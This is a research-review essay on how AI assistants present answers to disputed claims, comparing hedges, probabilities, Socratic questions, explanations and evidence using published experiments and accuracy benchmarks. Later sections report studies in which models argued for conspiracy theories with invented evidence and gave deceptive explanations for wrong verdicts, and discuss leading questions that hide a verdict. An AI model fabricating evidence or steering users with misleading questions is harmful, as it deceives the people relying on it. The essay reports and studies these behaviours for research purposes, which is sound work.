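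Developers might worry that admitting uncertainty will drive users away. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. One participant called the AI "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, which was rated 3.36, but they also did less to improve accuracy. Neither kind of hedge detectably changed how competent or honest people thought the system was.

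It was reasonable for people in that experiment to become less willing to use the AI, because they did better without it. Villavicencio and colleagues found that uncertainty displays had no significant effect on people's confidence in the AI's answers or their trust in the system. So far, the evidence that expressing uncertainty has a drawback comes from frequent first-person hedges by a system that was wrong half the time. A more accurate assistant would need to hedge less often.

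### Checking a number

Users can't check a probability. If an assistant gives a claim 80%, they can't see how it reached that figure, and the figure isn't proved wrong if the claim turns out to be false. Sánchez raises this objection on behalf of people who have to sign off on a conclusion, such as an analyst approving an investment. In a test with simulated financial documents, models had to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. On questions that took five linked look-ups, their accuracy ranged from only 38% to 71%, depending on the model.

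Sánchez reports that the models gave the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and argues that they should provide receipts instead. A receipt traces each statement to the specific evidence behind it, and is "the one thing a signer can check before signing". It does not show how strongly that evidence supports the conclusion, so a user with a receipt for every statement may still have to make a difficult judgment.

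Defenders of probabilities argue that anyone can score them over many answers without judging the reasoning behind each one. Suppose an assistant gives 80% to 100 unrelated claims and only 70 prove true. If 80% were right, the number of true claims would typically fall within about four of 80, so a shortfall of ten would rarely happen by chance. The Brier score also works when the probabilities differ from claim to claim.

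Few users will learn the outcome of 100 comparable claims, so developers or independent testers would have to publish separate scores for each kind of question. Forecasts take longer to score because testers have to wait for the events, as *AIA Forecaster* points out. If nobody ever establishes whether a claim is true, its probability can't be scored, and users can only look at how well the assistant has done on similar questions and examine the evidence it gives.

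## The case for asking questions instead of answering

A Socratic answer leaves the judgment to users, while a verdict or a probability gives them one the AI has already made. Supporters of the Socratic approach expect people to examine a claim more closely when they do the reasoning themselves, and to treat the conclusion as their own. Someone who has worked out why the wind turbine poster is wrong can explain the error to a friend instead of just repeating a verdict.

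In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) make the case for AI that asks questions when it helps doctors and others make decisions. They argue that an explanation starts from the AI's result and works back to the data, while a question can help people build their own reasoning. Questions can also reveal assumptions that people did not know they were making. People who can state their reasons can then justify a decision and take responsibility for it.

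Supporters have at least three techniques in mind. An assistant can turn its explanation into a question, ask users to commit to a judgment before they see its own, or hold an open dialogue in which each question depends on the user's last reply. Success with one is weak evidence for the others, since users who commit first still get an answer afterwards, while a purely Socratic assistant never gives one.

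### Turning an explanation into a question

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. They compared the effects of a question from an AI system, an explanation from it, and no feedback. The system was always correct about the logic.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the items, a statement that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The system's question was whether one bill's failure to bring about equality of opportunity meant that no other government action could.

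People recognised flawed arguments significantly more often when the system asked them questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one argument, that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing a game. Half of the participants accepted this as logical. When the system asked whether one aggressive player meant that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the faulty generalisation. The article does not say whether the half who accepted the argument had seen an explanation or no feedback, and one argument may not be typical.

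Questions did better even than explanations that were always right. Perhaps this is because people who agree with a conclusion can dismiss a statement that the argument for it is bad, but have to look at the argument to answer a question about it. The questions also made people keener to check other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, people wrote fewer follow-up questions after reading explanations.

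However, Danry and colleagues tested whether people could tell if an argument was logically sound, not whether they could tell if a claim was true. One stabbing does not show that video games cause aggression, but they still might. Someone could judge that argument correctly without learning whether video games cause aggression.

The Equality Bill item shows that checking an argument's logic doesn't establish whether its premises are true. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which Parliament did not repeal. The system's question directs attention to the faulty inference and away from the false premise, so a participant could answer correctly and still believe the law had been repealed.

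The questions also hinted at the flaw. A person who reads "does it follow?" can easily guess that the answer is no, so part of the gain may come from the hint. Danry and colleagues claim an improvement only for flawed statements. If the questions made people equally suspicious of sound arguments, they would be no better at telling the two apart.

Fischer and colleagues tried questions on a more specialised decision. They built a prototype that showed a question beside software predictions of how well three treatments for chronic low back pain would work. They chose the questions using *Questions* (2025), a taxonomy based on Socratic questioning. One question was whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant, with a note that it was close to a warning threshold of 50. Another was "Does the prediction change your initial judgement? If so, why?"

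Six spine specialists generally thought these questions would not help them much, because they already considered some of the factors and thought others unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful at the end of a tiring day, or for novices who might otherwise rely on the software. These opinions, gathered in interviews, do not show whether the questions would have prevented mistakes. But they suggest that a question helps only when it raises something the person has overlooked, and an assistant that knows little about a user has to guess what that is.

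### Committing to a judgment first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Its 199 American participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI, far simpler than a current assistant, recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

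Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence. Others used one of three slower designs, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table gives the share of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| What people saw | All meals | AI wrong |
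|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion immediately | 56% | 8% |
| One of the slower designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people followed it in 48% of choices with the slower designs and in 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. People with the slower designs still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

Across all the meals, the slower designs made no detectable difference to accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the slower designs and 72% with an immediate suggestion. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain on meals where it was wrong.

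The three slower designs did not differ detectably from one another. The experiment is therefore evidence for interrupting people in some way, but not for having them commit to an answer rather than wait half a minute.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of similar interventions in AI-assisted writing, reports that people in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The average ratings show a milder dislike. People rated the slower designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), but chance could explain these last two differences.

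People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a developer who picks the design users like best could let more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured people's need for cognition, or how motivated they are to think hard. When the AI was wrong, the slower designs raised the share of decisions that got both the ingredient and its best replacement right from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two groups benefited more evenly on the easier part of the task, picking the ingredient, where accuracy rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

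Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatry. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition. In other research it describes, people were less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the complete solution.

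Asking people to commit to an answer also assumes that they have something to base it on. On the meals that the AI got wrong, unaided participants picked the right ingredient from a list of roughly ten about half the time, so they knew something about food. A user who has never heard of energy payback would only be guessing. Two friends arguing about the poster have already committed themselves, so asking them to do it again adds little.

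An assistant could instead answer the question and also address the user's likely reasoning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's reasoning with a likely human answer. The contrastive explanations improved people's decision-making skills more, without reducing accuracy. For the wind turbine claim, the assistant could point out that people often think of the steel in a turbine and forget how many years it runs.

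### Open dialogue

An assistant in an open dialogue can respond to the particular mistake a user makes. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) presents a Socratic chatbot for student essays and describes a framework of questions that clarify ideas, probe assumptions and evidence, examine other perspectives and explore implications. It cites the experiment by Danry and colleagues to support questioning, but adds that the role of questions in longer writing and revision needs more study.

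*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to misinformation through LFTutor, a chatbot that discusses a fallacious statement with someone who believes it. If the statement is that a politician is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals, LFTutor separates the claim from the grounds for it and from the assumption that connects them, that a friend's scandals reflect on the politician.

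LFTutor is only partly Socratic. It asks for evidence when the user gives none and challenges any unsupported assumption the user relies on. But it also explains the flaw when the user asks, and it directly refutes the user's argument once the argument is complete but still flawed.

An ordinary chatbot struggles to keep such a conversation going. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to convince a simulated student that a passage from an American presidential debate was fallacious. Another AI model judged that, over 1,000 conversations, GPT-4o held its position in 8.7% and asked properly for evidence in 11.1%. When the same model followed LFTutor's procedure, the figures were 87.9% and 96.1%. Telling a chatbot to teach is evidently not enough, at least with a model of that generation.

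Twenty people then argued with both versions and rated LFTutor more helpful, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35. But Shi and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies. People can misjudge what helps them, as they did when they preferred the ingredient lists in the 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A conversation can also change beliefs without teaching a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI had immediate benefits but built no lasting discernment.

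### Facts the user does not have

Questions help people use what they already know, but they can't supply a missing fact. A user who guesses that a turbine needs forty years to repay its energy can reason correctly and still conclude that the poster is right. Si and colleagues used one claim that depended on Joe Torre's rank among baseball managers, and questions wouldn't help a user who has never seen the ranking.

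An assistant can supply facts and still leave the judgment to the user. Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work* describes experiments in which more than 1,000 people judged 22 news claims, either unaided or with evidence selected from PolitiFact. When the evidence was clear and relevant, people became six to seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones. Showing evidence achieves much of what supporters of Socratic answers want, without requiring users to know the facts already.

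A question can also include facts. The prototype by Fischer and colleagues included a question about when and where a patient had undergone surgery, along with the fact that previous operations reduce the effect of a new one by 15% to 25%. An assistant could likewise state the payback time and ask what it implies for a turbine that runs for thirty years.

None of these studies compared asking questions with presenting evidence on claims where people lacked the decisive fact. The objection is hard to dispute in principle, but the studies do not show how often it matters in ordinary disputes, where people may already know relevant facts that they aren't using.

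### Verdicts in disguise

Critics also object that a leading question delivers a verdict while hiding who made it. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, the system had already classified the Equality Bill argument as flawed, and its question had only one sensible answer. Users who gave that answer might feel that they had found the flaw themselves, although the system had directed them to it. LFTutor also starts from the position that the text is fallacious, and Shi and colleagues designed it to keep that position under pressure.

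One defence of asking questions is that users can check the reasoning themselves. They don't need special knowledge to see that the failure of one bill does not rule out every other policy, so they can reach that conclusion without trusting the AI. This defence is much weaker when the answer depends on facts. An assistant that wrongly believed the poster could ask, "How much coal does it take to make 260 tonnes of steel?" The question contains nothing false, but it leads users to consider the energy that goes into a turbine and ignore the energy it produces.

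A question can also include a false detail. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions for clinicians, a few of the questions mentioned information that was not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. Someone working out an answer may not check whether the question is based on a mistake.

Hiding the verdict also makes the assistant harder to hold to account. Testers can check verdicts and probabilities against the truth, but they can't check questions this way because questions are neither true nor false. An assistant that steered people towards false beliefs through questions alone could still have a perfect accuracy record. It would be more honest for an assistant that has reached a conclusion to state it when the user asks, or at the end of the exchange.

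Danry and colleagues could not measure how much harm a misleading question does, because their system made no mistakes. An experiment could measure this by using an AI that is sometimes wrong and comparing how often its questions and its explanations mislead people. It should also include neutral questions, such as "Does the evidence support the conclusion?", to separate the benefit of being prompted to think from the benefit of the hint in the AI's question.

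### Users who want an answer

Many people who ask whether the poster is right want an answer. If an assistant replies with questions, they can close the conversation or ask a different assistant. The ratings Buçinca and colleagues collected do not show how many would leave, because participants were paid to finish and every slower design eventually let them see a suggestion. The people who rated LFTutor had agreed to argue with a chatbot, so they were unlike someone with a passing question.

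The spine specialists thought good questions should fit the context, come at the right time, be answerable and not demand too much. Fewer people would probably leave an assistant that followed this advice. But these studies measured what people thought of the questions, not how many would leave if they were free to.

Even if a Socratic exchange helps the users who finish it, moderate losses from users who leave early could outweigh that benefit. As an invented example, suppose 78% of users reach the right conclusion after a verdict, compared with 85% of those who complete the exchange. If a third of users leave the exchange early and only 60% of them are right, accuracy among everyone who started it falls to about 77%, slightly below the 78% for a verdict. An experiment that counted only the people who finished would show a seven-point improvement.

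## How accurate the AI must be before a verdict helps more than evidence

If the AI is right often enough, users will be more accurate overall when it gives a verdict with an explanation than when it shows them evidence. Published experiments give enough detail to estimate roughly how often that is.

### Deriving the break-even accuracy

Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of questions. With a particular format, users answer correctly at rate *c* when the AI is right and at rate *w* when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy is:

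*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Call a verdict with an explanation format 1 and evidence format 2. They leave users equally accurate when:

*p* × *c*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *w*₁ = *p* × *c*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *w*₂

Format 1 gains *G* = *c*₁ − *c*₂ when the AI is right and loses *L* = *w*₂ − *w*₁ when it is wrong. The equation becomes *p* × *G* = (1 − *p*) × *L*, which gives:

break-even accuracy = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

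In the experiment by Si and colleagues, some users saw GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation, and others saw Wikipedia paragraphs. When GPT-3.5 was right, users with the verdict and explanation scored 8 points higher (87% to 79%). When it was wrong, they scored 19 points lower (35% to 54%). The two methods would therefore do equally well if the AI were right about 70% of the time, or 19/(8 + 19). If it were right half the time, users would score 66.5% with the paragraphs and 61% with the verdict and explanation. If it were right 90% of the time, they would score 76.5% with the paragraphs and 81.8% with the verdict and explanation.

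The table also includes a second comparison from that experiment, and its last two rows are from the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues. Everyone in the trivia experiment saw a verdict, so those two rows are about what to show beside a verdict, not whether to give one.

| Formats compared | Gain, AI right | Loss, AI wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation instead of paragraphs | 8 | 19 | 19/27 = 70% |
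| Verdict and explanation added to paragraphs | 8 | 11 | 11/19 = 58% |
| Explanation instead of source links | 4.8 | 14.6 | 14.6/19.4 = 75% |
| Explanation added to source links | 6.5 | 8.7 | 8.7/15.2 = 57% |

An AI therefore needs to be more accurate if its explanation replaces the evidence than if it accompanies the evidence. Based on figures from Irons and colleagues, the required accuracy is about 74% when an explanation replaces three paragraphs of evidence.

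Some pairs of formats have no break-even point. In the trivia experiment, people who saw an explanation with links were more accurate than people who saw only an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. On those figures, links are worth adding no matter how accurate the AI is.

These percentages are much less precise than they look, because each depends on a gain of only a few points. Si and colleagues had 16 people in each group, and the spread of their scores implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 5 points for the gain and 8.5 for the loss. Shifting both by one standard error moves the break-even to 45% (a gain of 13 and a loss of 10.5) or 90% (a gain of 3 and a loss of 27.5). Kim and colleagues had many more participants but found a smaller gain, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 57% to 93% around their 75%.

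An assistant could also apply the break-even accuracy to each question separately. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is likely to be correct and the source passages otherwise. The assistant could choose between them using a confidence score like the one Jain and colleagues used, since their AI's accuracy was below 70% when its confidence was low and well above 70% otherwise.

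### When some mistakes cost more

Someone who follows an AI's wrong answer about a medicine may come to more harm than someone who ignores a right one and asks a pharmacist. If accepting a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as rejecting a right one, each point of loss counts *k* times:

break-even accuracy = *kL* / (*G* + *kL*)

If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the accuracy at which the AI's verdict and explanation break even with paragraphs of evidence rises from 70% to 88%. The break-even accuracy for giving an explanation instead of links rises from 75% to 90%, and for adding an explanation to either kind of evidence it rises to about 80%. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, a verdict and explanation need 96% accuracy to break even with paragraphs.

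In a true-or-false dispute, people may care instead about which claims they end up believing. Suppose believing a false claim does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If the AI is equally accurate on true and false claims, and users respond to its verdicts in the same way on both, the break-even accuracy stays at 70%, because a wrong verdict can cause either kind of mistake.

If the AI is better at one kind of claim, the figure to compare with 70% is a weighted average of its accuracy on each. Let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the AI's accuracy on true claims and *b* its accuracy on false ones:

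weighted accuracy = [*t* × *a* + *k*(1 − *t*) × *b*] / [*t* + *k*(1 − *t*)]

A hypothetical AI judges 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones correctly, and sees equal numbers of each. Its ordinary accuracy is 77.5%, so its verdict would help more than the evidence paragraphs. If errors on false claims count three times as much as errors on true ones, its weighted accuracy is (95 + 3 × 60)/4, or about 69%, and the paragraphs would help slightly more. An AI that judged 60% of true claims and 95% of false ones correctly would have a weighted accuracy of about 86%.

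Real systems can be this uneven. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3.5 recognised most of the false headlines but few of the true ones.

### How accurate current assistants are

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news, in six languages. The chatbots could search the web and chose each answer from five options. Their average accuracy was 88.1%, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

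People who consult an assistant don't usually supply five answer options. On one day's questions, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% or 71% without them. This is close to the accuracy at which replacing evidence with an explanation breaks even. However, the scoring was strict, because the researchers marked a figure wrong if the BBC article didn't support it, even when another source did.

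*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 questions about news and politics to the May 2026 versions of four assistants. An AI judge checked each factual claim in the assistants' answers.

| Model | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 3.62% |

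Neither column gives *p*, the share of questions on which the verdict is right. The answers contained 11 to 19 claims on average, so an assistant could reach the right verdict and still get a date wrong. For most of these assistants, *p* is therefore probably higher than the figure in the first column.

The ranking is also uncertain, because the judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and may have been lenient towards GPT-5.5's answers. It was also sometimes too strict. When senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false but other experts had accepted, they sided with the judge or found real ambiguity in 60% of them.

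NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) comes closer to measuring verdicts. In July, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their supporters. On average, the chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story from the start, so NPR did not count a Meta AI answer that repeated a false story and expressed doubt only in its sixth paragraph.

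All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. A failure to debunk can also be a refusal to answer, which leaves users without help but does not mislead them. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53%, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

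Smaller tests have produced higher scores. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly. *Althea* (2026) compares several tools on ten fact-checked claims. ChatGPT with GPT-5 got all ten right, Google's AI Mode nine and Perplexity eight. Ten claims are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since an assistant that is right on 75% of such claims would get all ten right in about one in 18 such tests.

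In most of these tests, the assistants were accurate enough for an explanation to be worth adding to the evidence. The stronger assistants also exceeded the 70% to 75% accuracy needed for an explanation to replace the evidence, but weaker ones may not have. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the required accuracy rises to between 88% and 90%, which many assistants did not reach.

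### Whether disputed questions are harder

Accuracy seems to be lower on disputed subjects, but perhaps not by much. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes the same tests as Wilde and colleagues and reports at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, compared with an average of about 29% for the four assistants across all subjects. Both figures come from questions about the news, so they show only that elections were harder than the average news topic.

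*ConsistencyAI* (2025) examined whether models give different groups of people the same facts. The models' answers were less consistent on contested subjects such as immigration and crime, though the average scores for different topics were only about 0.1 apart, and the highest was 0.92. These scores don't measure accuracy, because a model can give everyone the same wrong answer.

A chatbot's accuracy can depend far more on the wording of a question than on its subject. Suzgun and colleagues made one detail false in questions about real events, for example by attributing another organisation's figure to the Heritage Foundation. Four chatbots answered 88% to 96% of the original questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

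People in a dispute often ask questions that assume their side is right. Someone who believes the poster might ask why wind turbines never generate as much energy as it took to build them, instead of whether they do. If an AI were right on only 19% of such questions, the rates from Si and colleagues imply that users would be right 45% of the time with its verdict and explanation, and 59% of the time with the paragraphs of evidence.

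Chatbots do better when the false premise is already well known. Half of the questions in the NPR test were leading. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise. Suzgun and colleagues designed their changes to be subtle, so their results may be worse than users would normally see.

An AI's accuracy on a claim may depend more on whether anyone has published a good check of it than on how many people dispute it. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models perform well on claims checked by PolitiFact when they are given a database of fact-checks. An old claim such as the one about wind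 turbines should therefore be easier to judge than a rumour from this morning. But a published check does not guarantee a correct answer. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models about false claims it had already written about.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rates *c* and *w* come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and from questions that researchers chose because people find them difficult. On easier questions, users would probably reject more wrong verdicts, which would lower the break-even accuracy, but they would also gain less from right ones, which would raise it.

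Users may also rely more on an AI as it improves. Suzgun and colleagues point out that a 95%-accurate system encourages reliance in a way that a 70%-accurate one does not. If users accepted every verdict, *c* would be 100% and *w* would be 0%, so their accuracy would equal the AI's. The AI would then need to be right 72% of the time (54/75) to match the paragraphs, almost the same as before. If it were right 95% of the time, users who accepted every verdict would be 17 percentage points more accurate than users who read the paragraphs.

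People may mistakenly carry this trust over to questions on which the AI is much weaker. Someone who has seen an assistant answer well for months has little reason to suspect that it will accept a false detail in a question about this morning's news. If it were right on only half of such questions, users who always deferred to it would be right 50% of the time, compared with 66.5% for users who read the paragraphs.

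A better AI may also make errors that are harder to notice. In 40.7% of the cases where users rejected GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts, they did so because the explanation contradicted itself. If a newer model never contradicted itself and users accepted its wrong verdicts in those cases, *w* would fall from 35% to about 21%, and the break-even accuracy would rise from 70% to about 81%.

But evidence can fail for the same reason as the verdict. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the chatbots' errors to searches that found either nothing useful or the wrong source. In one case, chatbots relied on English-language sources that said Indians made up 10% to 12% of the world's merchant sailors, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. A user shown the English sources would have found support for the wrong answer.

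Poorer evidence lowers the break-even accuracy, because users lose less by relying on the verdict. In the older experiment, the paragraphs that Si and colleagues retrieved, ten per claim, lacked some of the evidence needed to judge 18.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5 was right on 67.6% of these claims, compared with 80.4% of the others, and users who saw the paragraphs were also less accurate on them. The evidence may be worse outside Wikipedia. NPR found that ordinary search results failed to challenge the false stories more often than the chatbots did.

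For some disputes *p* has no clear meaning, because experts don't agree on the answer. When Wilde and colleagues had experts check the same claims independently, the experts' agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to judge. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over how many states that requires. The researchers told the experts to mark ambiguous claims as true, so a high score does not show that an assistant recognises an unsettled question. Testers could add "unsettled" as a third correct verdict, but experts would have to agree on when it applies.

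### Measurements that would update the figures

Researchers would get a better estimate by showing people a current assistant's answers, including its mistakes, to disputes that users have brought to it. They would randomly assign people to see a verdict with an explanation, the evidence, or both, and report *c* and *w* separately for true and false claims. They should also use the assistant's own search to retrieve the evidence, so that a failed search affects both formats.

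The study would have to be large. Measuring an eight-point gain to within about two points takes roughly 2,800 independent judgments per format on claims the AI gets right, and Si and colleagues had about 250. Mistakes are harder to study, because an AI that is right 95% of the time provides only about 1,000 judgments of wrong answers in every 20,000. Showing wrong answers more often would save money but might make users more suspicious than they are in ordinary use. It would be safer to collect real errors in advance and show each person only one or two among many correct answers. Following the same people for several months would show whether they check less as they come to trust the assistant.

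Testers can update *p* with far less work, since they need only the assistant's answers and a reliable set of verdicts. They should update it for each kind of question whenever the model or its search changes, because accuracy does not always improve. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later.

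## Whether evidence informs people or only persuades them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, set out two possibilities: facts can change people's minds because they are good reasons, or only because they sound like good reasons. If people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and true claims have better evidence behind them, then an AI that offers plenty of evidence should tend to move people towards the truth. But if people can't check facts during a conversation, false claims may persuade them just as well. Showing evidence would then not protect people from being misled, and an assistant that was wrong could do more harm with a detailed case than with a bare verdict.

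In most experiments on this question, participants read explanations that a chatbot wrote in its own words and filled with factual claims. They seldom had an outside source to compare those claims with.

### Conversations with and without facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they found credible and gave their reasons. An AI condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis covers people whose first rating was 50 or above. They talked to GPT-4 in the first experiment or GPT-5.2 in the second, then rated the statement again.

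In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

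Only the version without facts differed clearly from the standard dialogue. Among people who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 after the standard dialogue, compared with 5.7% after the version without facts. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so tone and length may still matter a little.

These results suggest that people respond to the content of an argument. When the researchers asked the AI for short replies, it used about half as many words, mainly by dropping friendly remarks, and kept most of its evidence. Belief fell at least as much as with longer replies. People who became less convinced of their theory mostly credited the AI's facts and logic.

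However, the AI argued against the theory every time, so the experiment can't show whether false claims would have worked equally well. It also didn't test a bare verdict. In the version without facts, the AI still called the theory false, but it filled its replies with stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks. A plain "That is false" might have worked better or worse than those replies.

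In the second experiment, some participants received a single message tailored to their belief instead of a dialogue. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a dialogue and 1.4 in a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. The difference between the effects of the message and the dialogue could be due to chance. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a long exchange, which matters because people often want only one answer from an assistant.

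People might also have changed their minds out of deference to AI, but trust in AI explains only part of the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this by combining the second experiment with two they had published in 2024. The effect was about two points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. But among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief still fell 10.7 points further than in the control groups.

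In the 2024 experiments, which used GPT-4, the fall in belief had not changed substantially two months later. The newer experiments reproduced the immediate effect, including with GPT-5.2, but measured belief only right after the conversation.

### The same method used for false claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the AI was usually on the accurate side when it argued against them.

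| Model | Rise in belief, AI arguing for | Fall in belief, AI arguing against | False claims, AI arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The first two versions of GPT-4o were about as effective at raising people's belief in a theory as at lowering it. The researchers allowed Claude, Gemini and Grok to invent evidence, and which of the two effects was larger varied by model. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

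A detailed case can therefore persuade people of something false, at least when they start out unsure. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, though, large shifts were more common when the AI argued for the truth. When it argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

The accurate side also did better when people wrote a mock social media post about the theory. The proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most nine points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, and that rise could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

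### Wrong answers with and without reasons

A wrong verdict can mislead people even without reasons, so researchers need to know how much more it misleads them when the AI adds reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They could revise each rating after seeing a verdict from GPT-3, a model long since superseded. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw explanations.

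Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict.

Danry and colleagues also found that explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than explanations for right ones did. Someone who already rates a true headline as probably true has much more room to change that rating when the AI disagrees than when it agrees, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that false arguments are better.

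For false headlines, explanations were 0.35 points less persuasive when their logic didn't support the verdict. But people who considered themselves well informed about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

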